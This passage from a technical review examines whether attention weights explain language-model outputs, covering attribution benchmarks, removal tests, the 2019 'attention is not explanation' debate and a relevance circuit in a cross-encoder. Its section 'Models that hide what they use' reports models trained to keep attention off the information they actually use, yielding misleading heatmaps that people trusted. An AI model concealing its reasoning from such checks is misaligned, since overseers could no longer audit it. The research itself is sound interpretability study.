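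To test this, the researchers used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from two passages. For each question, they chose an answer and wrote five passages, each meant to be enough on its own to lead Llama-3.1-8B to that answer. They added these to the collection from which a search program retrieved 50 passages. Each method then had to pick the five passages responsible for the model's answer. Precision is the share of a method's picks that were correct.

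| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| TracLLM, a step-by-step search using several removal-based scores | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Giving the model each passage alone | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Average attention | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| ContextCite | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Single removals | 0.27 | 27.1 |

Single removals did worst by far, as the bridge example suggests. AT2 did worse than the plain average, perhaps because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the heads that matter depend on the task. But AT2 did better than the average on three sets of longer texts, where the inserted passages were instructions (0.87 against 0.77 on one set). So learned coefficients don't always improve on the plain average outside the conditions in which they were learned.

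This test is somewhat indirect, because the researchers scored attention on whether it found the passages they had inserted, not the passages whose removal changed the answer. They also used Llama's attention to trace answers written by closed models. In another dataset, with three inserted passages per question, Llama's attention found 97% of the inserted passages for GPT-5's answers, the same share as for Llama's own. Llama's attention can't reveal what GPT-5 computed, so the test must partly measure how well attention finds passages that match a given answer, whichever model wrote it.

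### Changing the attention directly

Another approach is to change the attention weights instead of the text. Researchers have replaced attention weights in classifiers since 2019, and masking the QRHeads showed that a model can depend on a few heads to find a sentence. A milder change is to make every head attend somewhat more to certain tokens.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of all function words, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, by up to 2 before the softmax in four small models. They suspected that these words help a model carry information across a clause. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on a function word rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 (16%) in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 (24%) in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

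The extra attention made no significant difference in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B and seemed to be harmful in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, it was slightly helpful at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly harmful at longer ones, with a net effect of about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive.

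This is weak evidence about ranking sentences, mainly because the researchers changed the attention to function words, not to sentences that contain an answer. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, and the two LLaMA models had only two random seeds each. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so it may have been smaller at the distances where they found no benefit. The rise of 16 to 24% is also surprisingly small, since adding 2 to a score multiplies the weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. They report the outcome as a change in "degradation", but their methods section defines this only in terms of attention weights, so it is unclear how much we can infer from it about the models' predictions.

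Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls more steeply with distance are worse at recalling a fact. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of cases and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what the attention would predict. But between 5 and 80 tokens, attention fell by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model that kept more attention also had better recall. Stronger evidence for their view is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, where they scored about 36%, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

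Nguyen and Salim's experiment on false claims is more relevant to sentences, but reducing the attention clearly helped only one of ten models. Together, these experiments suggest that moderately changing attention often has little effect on the output, even when attention correlates with the output.

### Influence within written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a sentence in the prompt can influence the answer through the sentences in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that most methods count only the direct influence of the prompt on the answer. Suppose the model in the bridge example first writes a sentence of reasoning, G, and then its answer. The invented shares of direct influence are:

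| Influence on | From S2 | From S3 | From G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (the reasoning) | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| The answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Counting only direct influence puts S3 ahead of S2, by 0.2 to 0.1. But most of the answer's influence comes from G, which in turn drew mostly on S2. Including this route gives S2 a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and S3 a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. For longer reasoning, with A as the matrix of direct shares, the total influence is

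$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

This method resembles attention rollout, but it follows influence from token to token through the generated text instead of from layer to layer. It works with any measure of direct influence, and Walker and Ewetz tried five. One multiplied attention weights by integrated gradients, which measure how the output responds as the input changes step by step from a blank to the real text. In all 80 comparisons on three datasets, removing the top-ranked sentences affected the output more when the ranking included indirect influence.

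They also measured how evenly the scores covered the sentences needed to solve a maths problem. Coverage improved by 40% on average. For the attention-based method, it rose from 0.52 to 0.62 in one Llama model but changed by less than 0.03 in the other three. This measure also assumes a model draws about equally on every sentence it needs, which may not be true.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied how sentences in a model's reasoning influence each other. They used 20 solutions to hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 144 sentences each. They had the model continue from a given sentence's position 100 times, rather than deleting the sentence. They then compared the final answers after the original sentence with those after a sentence that meant something different. The model therefore always works from natural text, and the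 comparison includes the effects of everything the sentence leads the model to write later.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, needs only three bits. In the 13th sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence would not have revealed its importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across the problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally influenced the answer more than those that carried out a calculation.

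The researchers then looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They chose the 16 heads with the most uneven attention, ignoring attention between sentences fewer than four apart. These heads also attended mostly to sentences that plan, reconsider or check. But the rank correlation between the attention a sentence gets from these heads and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues see this as support for their account, but the correlation is too weak to rank individual sentences reliably. They also note that a sentence's position affects how much attention it gets from these heads.

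In a third test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions for later tokens changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Both figures are low partly because blocking attention leaves the later sentences as they are, including any that repeat the blocked one, while resampling lets the model write new ones.

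AT2 did much better on a similar task. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it predicted which parts of the reasoning influenced the final response about as well as fits that used many removals. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept the rest of the reasoning fixed and trained AT2's coefficients to predict the effects of this kind of removal. Attention can therefore be a good guide to which written steps the model uses for its response, but a much weaker guide to which step changed the course of the reasoning.

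### Objections to removal as a standard

Deleting words can create a text unlike anything the model saw in training, so a drop in probability might come from the strange input instead of the missing information. Removing one whole sentence may have little of this effect, but removing a random half of the tokens leaves fragments. In their tests, Walker and Ewetz replace sentences with tokens that normally mark the end of a text, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

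*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a gentler test. The test blanks out each word's input vector at random, with a lower chance for words with high scores, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. The paper finds that this favours methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention from the last layer kept 17. Random scores also got the better result, 0.132 against 0.052.

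To make the comparison fair, each method's scores are raised to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. Attention beat random scores at choosing words to keep, with averages of 0.493 against 0.427 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.461 against 0.365 in Mistral 7B. When the test removed the high-scoring words, attention was no better than random in Llama (0.768 against 0.779) and barely better in Mistral (0.507 against 0.499). Most methods beat random scores only when the target share was above half. These results concern single words and the raw attention of one layer, so they don't contradict AT2, but they show that the details of a removal test can decide which method seems best.

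Another solution is to train the model on incomplete text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one. Hidden tokens are therefore normal input for this model, so hiding a sentence is a fairer test of that sentence's influence. This doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way. It also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because hiding S2 would still leave the year in S3.

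## The argument over whether attention is an explanation

Before 2019, papers on text classifiers often presented a heatmap of the input, with the most-attended words shaded darkest, as the reason for the model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no formal test of this practice, so they ran several and concluded in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

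The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. A faithful explanation agrees with other measures of which inputs were important.
2. If very different weights would give the same output, the weights do not explain that output.
3. Attention weights disagree with the other measures, and very different weights often do give the same output.

If all three are true, attention weights are not faithful explanations. Critics mostly accept the measurements behind the argument but object to its requirement that an explanation agree with other measures and be unique.

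### The evidence for the sceptical argument

Most of Jain and Wallace's models began with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention head gave each vector a weight, and a small classifier made its prediction from the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace used seven two-way classification tasks, two tasks of answering questions about texts, and one task of predicting whether one sentence in a pair implies the other. For comparison, they also trained models without a BiLSTM, in which each word's vector depends on that word alone.

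They compared the attention weights with two other measures: the gradient for each word, and the change in the output when they removed the word. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ. If C pairs of words are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

In the invented bridge example, attention mass ranks the sentences S1, S2, S3, S4, while contribution ranks them S2, S3, S1, S4. The two rankings agree on the order of four of the six sentence pairs, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The table gives the average τ between attention and the other measures on five of the datasets, with a range where it differed between classes.

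| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Removal, BiLSTM | Gradient, no BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two measures put a random pair of words in the same order a little over two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Agreement was much higher without the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a BiLSTM mixes information from the whole text into every vector, so the weight at a word's position applies to more than that word.

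They then tested whether other weights would have given the same output. First they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. Then they searched for weights α̃ that were as different as possible from the original weights α but barely changed the output ŷ:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \operatorname{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

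JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The limit ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

The model gave a film review containing the words "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a high weight on "waste". A search for different weights that would preserve the prediction found a set that emphasised "was" instead and still gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. In most datasets, the search often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible. The main exception was notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Moving the weights to other words did change those predictions, probably because they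 depend on a few words.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter, whatever words those vectors represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Some of their models attend to whole sentences, which makes the results especially relevant to ranking sentences. With a recurrent encoder, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the class in 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 5% for a random sentence. The top sentence therefore matters more than a random one, but the class usually stays the same without it. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to show the topic, which is the same redundancy as between S2 and S3.

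To allow for this, they removed items in order, starting from the top of the ranking, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight usually needed fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, it needed fewer for more than half of the texts. In models with no encoder, ranking by the weights needed about as many removals as ranking by the gradient, or fewer. So the weights perform worst where the model mixes information before the attention layer, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's results.

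### Does an explanation have to agree with other measures?

This requirement makes sense only if the other measures agree with each other. Jain and Wallace found that in their BiLSTM models, the gradient and removal measures agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. SNLI was an exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing.

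Results differ for transformers. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five other measures in a BiLSTM and in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One of these, LIME, repeatedly masks random words and fits a simple model to the results. On IMDb reviews, its τ with integrated gradients was 0.65 in the BiLSTM but only 0.11 in DistilBERT. Even between two ways of approximating the same quantity, known as SHAP, τ fell from 0.70 to 0.11.

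Neely and colleagues used rollout to measure attention in DistilBERT. On IMDb, rollout's correlations with the four measures other than LIME were between 0.14 and 0.25, while LIME's correlations with the same four were all 0.11 or lower. If low agreement rules out attention as an explanation of this model, it also rules out LIME.

Part of the disagreement comes from how τ counts pairs. Suppose two rankings of a 179-word review agree perfectly on the five words that matter and put the other 174 in unrelated orders. Their τ would be about 0.06, because nearly all the pairs consist of two unimportant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem but point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and removal. That is a good answer for their BiLSTM models but not for DistilBERT, where only two pairs of measures agree even moderately, and in each pair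 one measure is built on the other.

The measures also test different things, since the gradient reflects the effect of a small change to a word and removal reflects the effect of taking the whole word away. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if both explain the same output, use the same baseline (such as a blank text) and have run for long enough to be accurate. Few comparisons with attention meet these conditions.

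An explanation should still agree with whichever measure tests its claim, a weaker requirement that is hard to reject. If the claim is that an answer depended on certain sentences, the right measure is the effect of removing them. AT2 learns its coefficients from removals for this reason, so low agreement with gradients would not count against it.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is that a model's attention weights can't vary freely, because the model computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace removed this constraint and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output the same, which makes its success unsurprising. Shuffling the weights changed the output more for the questions about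 CNN articles, which have more possible answers.

Their second objection is that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one. In the bridge example, a head could copy "1987" from either S2 or S3. If it put its weight on S2 and copied the year from there, that is still how it got the answer, even though S3 would have worked equally well. But if moving all the weight to S1, the sentence about the council meeting, left the answer unchanged, the weight on S2 would have been unnecessary. Alternative weights are therefore strong evidence against an explanation only when they point to text that couldn't have supplied the answer.

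Jain responds in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint talk by one author from each side. He accepts that several valid causes can exist, but asks whether attention shows which one the model used. Neither side's experiments on alternative weights answer that question.

Wiegreffe and Pinter did propose a fairer test of uniqueness, in which a complete model has to produce the alternative weights itself. They trained an adversary, a, to match the predictions of an ordinary model, b, while making its attention as different as possible:

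$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \operatorname{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights, and λ sets how much the difference in weights counts. The same parameters had to work for every text. The table shows F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses. The adversaries whose scores appear in the table had an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 from the ordinary model. The weights in the last column come from other adversaries, which were trained to differ more and had an average JSD of 0.58 to 0.65.

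| Dataset | Ordinary model | Equal weights on all words | Adversary | Simple model with ordinary weights | Simple model with adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

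On SST, giving every word the same weight worked almost as well as learned attention. The difference was even smaller on two news datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Shuffled weights can be expected to work well when equal weights do, so some of Jain and Wallace's datasets were poor tests of whether attention is an explanation.

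The adversary results mostly support the sceptics. All four models in the table's "Adversary" column matched the ordinary models while using clearly different weights. On IMDb, another adversary reached a JSD of 0.62, close to the maximum, and still scored 0.905. On Diabetes, however, pushing the JSD to 0.65 lowered the score to 0.690, worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that changing the weights text by text, as Jain and Wallace had done, makes them seem freer to vary than they are. Some variation is normal, since the weights on notes without diabetes differed a good deal when Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the ordinary diabetes model from different random starting points.

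The last two columns come from a simple model that processes each word separately and has to use weights from elsewhere. It did well with the ordinary model's weights. With the adversaries' weights it did much worse on three of the four datasets, and on both sets of film reviews it would have done better with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures real information about which words matter.

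This is good evidence that the weights point to informative words, but weaker evidence that they describe how the model used those words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) suggest that a model trained to have unusual weights moves information between positions before the attention layer. Such a model might put its weight on "was" because its vector for "was" contains the information about "waste". The weights would then correctly show which vectors the model used, but would be a poor guide to which words the information came from.

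### Models that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, were sceptical of attention as an explanation but also doubted the earlier evidence against it. They pointed out that a model never produces the weights Jain and Wallace searched for, so nobody would rely on those weights as an explanation. They instead trained models to keep attention away from certain words while still using those words.

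In one task, BERT had to tell whether a biography was about a man or a woman. It was right 72.8% of the time without pronouns and 100% with them, and on average 80.8% of its attention went to the pronouns. After it was trained to keep its attention off the pronouns, their share was below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%, which the model could not have reached without using them. In another task, a BERT model judged film reviews while giving almost no attention to the review. Smaller models lost much of their accuracy on that task when they were trained to hide their attention.

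Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which smaller models did this. A BiLSTM passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions, and it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly after the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero. A model that couldn't pass information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, which compensated for their small weights.

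They also showed heatmaps to three graduate students and asked whether a person's gender had influenced the model's guess about whether that person was a physician or a surgeon. The models did use gender, but the students said yes in only 66% of cases for the ordinary model and in none for the model trained to hide it. The students rated the misleading heatmaps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, giving them 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00.

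Only three people took part, but the accuracy figures alone show that low attention to a passage doesn't prove that a model ignored it. This doesn't mean that ordinary training leads to concealment. The risk is greatest when someone has a reason to make a model's attention look good, such as a regulator's inspection.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The students judged whether the heatmaps looked convincing but had no way to judge whether the heatmaps were correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the first quality, plausibility, from the second, faithfulness. Much of the 2019 dispute was about which of the two an "explanation" must have. Jain and Wallace wanted faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that by some definitions a plausible account is enough, even if other accounts exist.

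In the bridge example, the explanation "the model took the year from S2" could be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the model answers "1987" and its calibrated attention ranks S2 first. A person would also choose S2, because it states outright when the bridge closed. But suppose the model still answers "1987" when only the year in S2 is changed to 1978, and answers "1978" when only the year in S3 is changed. The answer then follows S3 in both tests, which the heatmap alone would not reveal.

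If the answer stayed at "1987" even with 1978 in both sentences, the year probably came from the model's training and not from any sentence in the prompt, however high that sentence's attention mass. Two conflicting years might change how the model processes the prompt, but the edits are still a far better test of the explanation than a person's opinion of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject human labels, because an explanation has to be able to account for the model's wrong answers too. Neely and colleagues recommend checking explanations against human intuition instead of other measures, but this would test only plausibility.

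Being useful to people is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

They also identify assumptions behind the existing tests of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial test assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful, since two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. An adversary with the same predictions but different weights shows another way to do the task, but the ordinary model's weights may still describe how that model reasons. Removal tests often assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is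 false for S2 and S3.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. One more counterexample therefore adds little. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. By this standard, a ranking method that accurately predicts the effect of removing sentences in one model can be useful there, even if it fails in another.

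### What carries over to current models

The 2019 studies mostly examined one attention head on top of a recurrent network. Jain and Wiegreffe contrast this with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which has about 160,000 attention distributions for a text of 100 tokens (40 layers of 40 heads at each position). They now agree that attention in the older networks could sometimes be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and model. They think attention is no longer very useful for explaining individual outputs on the tasks people now give to transformers, but is still important for understanding how the models work in general.

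The mixing of information also occurs in transformers, which mix words before most of their attention layers. The experiments with alternative weights are harder to apply to transformers. In the 2019 models, the classifier's only input from the text was one weighted sum, so replacing the weights replaced everything it received. In a transformer, changing one head's weights leaves thousands of others in place, and changing a whole layer's weights alters the inputs of every later layer. A language model also chooses among many thousands of tokens rather than two classes, so different weights may be less likely to produce the same output.

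Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, present a case where weights look wrong but are informative. They trained a transformer to translate German into English, and for each English word they took the German word that received the most attention as it was being predicted. Even in the best layer, 47.7% of these matches were wrong according to human annotators. (The error rate of 29.8% that Kobayashi and colleagues reported is for matching the English word the model has just read, which is easier.)

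In most of the errors, the attention went to the German full stop or the end-of-sentence token. At least one of these has a value vector of almost zero length, so attending to it takes very little from the German text. The model then relies more on the English it has already written. For instance, it can predict "gentlemen" after "ladies and" with hardly any use of the German. To confirm this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added noise to the German words or to the earlier English words and measured how much the prediction varied. For prepositions, which depend heavily on the surrounding English, more than half of the attention went to the ending tokens in 49.1% of cases, compared with only 6.8% for numbers.

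The weights therefore contain information about how much the model uses the source sentence, even when they don't show which word it is translating. The paper's full title says that the weights "largely explain model predictions", which is too strong. The researchers needed the lengths of the value vectors to interpret the weights, and they mostly use one sentence to illustrate how the weights relate to individual predictions. But the result is a good reason not to dismiss weights because they look implausible. Attention to a full stop shows that the source mattered little, though a person would call it a mistake.

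Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention, in which most weights are exactly zero, is easier to interpret, using BiLSTMs and small transformers on three classification tasks. As the weights became sparser, they matched the importance of the input words less closely. Each vector entering the attention layer still drew on many words, so a short list of attended positions did not translate into a short list of words. Meister and colleagues also say that the importance of the words becomes more evenly spread as sparsity increases, but the negative correlations they report would mean the opposite by their own definitions.

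Newer work is more encouraging. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a pretrained language model with sparse attention. In one example, which traced how the word "large" leads the model to answer "small", five pairs of key and query vectors in late layers carried 80% of the effect. The same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also presents sparse training as a remedy for attention that is too diffuse to interpret. This doesn't contradict Meister and colleagues, because the newer method traces effects through the whole network instead of reading the weights as a ranking of words. It also explains the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

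Researchers still disagree in 2026. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, shuffled the input token vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores. The attention maps still looked as if they followed the structure of language. The paper does not measure how structured the maps looked, but if scrambled input can produce a sensible-looking map, looking sensible is poor evidence that a map is faithful.

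*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model went on to use it and 0.012 when it didn't. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal and not a direct indicator of how a model uses information. It averages the weights over all heads, so it could have missed a difference in a few of them. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study, compared several kinds of text inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. This study also averaged attention over heads, and it used only one layer.

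In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) defend the middle position that attention is a "partial but valuable" signal, provided that researchers test it by intervening in the model. Researchers can use the weights to choose which heads or sentences to examine, then switch off a head to test whether the model needs it. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that this test can mislead, because two heads that do the same job may each look unnecessary when a researcher switches off only one.

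## How transformers compute relevance when they rank text

A full explanation of a ranking would show which words in the question and the text match, how much each match counts, how the model combines the matches, and how it turns the result into a final score. Attention weights describe only part of this computation. *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) traced these steps in a small model that ranks search results and found that the model works much like BM25, the word-matching formula often used to select candidates for re-ranking.

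### BM25 and cross-encoders

BM25 scores a passage d by adding up one term for each word t in the question q:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

TF (term frequency) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. IDF (inverse document frequency) is higher for words that occur in fewer documents of the collection, so "bridge" counts for more than "the". The constant k₁ limits the benefit of repeating a word, which is called term saturation. With k₁ = 1.2 and a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.38 for two and 1.96 for ten, and it never reaches 2.2. The rest of the denominator compares the passage's length |d| with the average length avgdl, and b determines how much extra length lowers the score.

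In the bridge example, suppose the IDF is 2 for "old", 3 for "bridge" and "closed", and 0 for all other words. With b = 0.75 and an average length of 10 tokens, S2 scores 7.7, S3 scores 4.0, S4 scores 3.6 and S1 scores 0. S3 gets no credit for "closure", because BM25 counts only exact matches. If "closure" counted as half an occurrence of "closed", S3 would score 5.5.

A cross-encoder is a model that reads the question and one passage together and outputs a single score. Lu and colleagues studied a cross-encoder based on MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT with 12 layers and about 33 million parameters. The cross-encoder has no causal mask, so tokens in the question and the passage can attend to each other. The input starts with a special classification token, and a small classifier turns that token's final vector into the score.

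To rank the four bridge sentences, a cross-encoder would run four times, scoring one sentence each time. Its attention heads would never compare one of these sentences with another, and the ranking would come from sorting the scores afterward.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a component of a model carries the information that makes two outputs differ. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, used it on models that answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a passage answers a question. The method takes three runs:

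1. The model reads the question with a relevant passage, and the researchers save the output of one component, such as an attention head.
2. The model reads the same question with an irrelevant passage.
3. The model reads the irrelevant passage again, but the researchers replace the component's output with the saved one.

If the third answer moves towards the first, the component carries some of the difference. With L for the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before the softmax, the effect is

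$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

For instance, if L is 4 with the relevant passage, −2 with the irrelevant one and −1.4 after patching, the effect is 0.1, meaning that patching the head restored a tenth of the difference.

Lu and colleagues used a stricter version called path patching, which lets the copied output affect only one chosen later component and freezes everything else. This shows whether one component passes information directly to another. They started at the final score and worked backwards.

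Their pairs of passages differed by one added word. For example, one passage was "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and they added either "Quebec", an exact match for a word in the question, or "Toronto", a related word. The same heads carried the effect in both cases (a correlation of 0.99), but exact matches changed the score more.

### The circuit in a small cross-encoder

The computation starts with 13 matching heads in layers 0 to 8. In these heads, question words attend to identical words in the passage and, more weakly, to words with similar meanings. The correlation between attention weight and similarity of meaning was 0.50 in the matching heads and 0.13 in the others.

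Lu and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. The mean score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for passages with an added exact match, and from −2.0 to −4.6 for passages with an added related word. A comparison with 13 random heads would have made this result easier to interpret, but the first drop is very large.

The matching heads also show term saturation. In most of them, attention to a question word rises sharply when the word first appears in the passage and much less with each repetition. The evidence that these heads correct for length is poor because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, attention falls as irrelevant sentences are added, but according to the appendix, it rises as the relevance score falls.

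Two heads in layers 8 and 9 then pass on information about which question words matter. In both heads, every question word attends mainly to the question's one or two rarest words. Lu and colleagues think this spreads information about the most important matches over the whole question. BM25 has no such step, since it treats each word separately.

A cross-encoder sees only one question and one passage at a time, so it can't count how many documents contain a word and must have learned during training which words are rare. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2022) found signs of this knowledge in BERT in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*. Lu and colleagues later located it in MiniLM's embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its first vector. They split the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. The strongest pattern assigns one number to each token,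 and these numbers had a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency (IDF).

They then edited the numbers to test whether the model uses them. For the question "computer science department number", one passage repeated the word "computer" and another repeated "science". Making "computer" look rarer raised the first passage's score more than the second's. Making it look more common had the opposite effect, with small reversals at some edit strengths. This is much better evidence than the correlation, although the passages were very artificial.

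Finally, four heads in layer 10 combine the signals. Their important weights run from the classification token to the words of the question, and each head focuses on words of a different rarity. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), reports correlations of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.78 between attention and IDF for three of the heads. The fourth has a correlation of 0.21 and attends mostly to common words.

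These heads receive information about the passage through their value vectors. By layer 10, the vector for "bridge" in the question contains information about how well the word matched the passage, and the heads copy that information to the classification token. Someone who looked only at the attention weights in this layer would see a ranking of the question's words and learn nothing about the passage.

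### How well the formula predicts the model's scores

To check the whole account, Lu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the cross-encoder's scores from a simple formula:

$$\text{score} \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i \big(a_i\, r_i + b_i\, M_i + c_i\, r_i M_i\big)$$

Here r is the rarity of question word i, a value taken from the embedding matrix with its sign reversed, and M is the attention mass from that word to the passage in the 13 matching heads. A regression fits the coefficients, including a weight for each head. The product of r and M corresponds to IDF times TF in BM25.

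On new examples with questions of up to five tokens, the reconstructed scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the real ones, compared with 0.42 for ordinary BM25. Across 12 other datasets, with a separate regression for each question length, the median correlation was 0.84 for the reconstructed scores and 0.46 for BM25.

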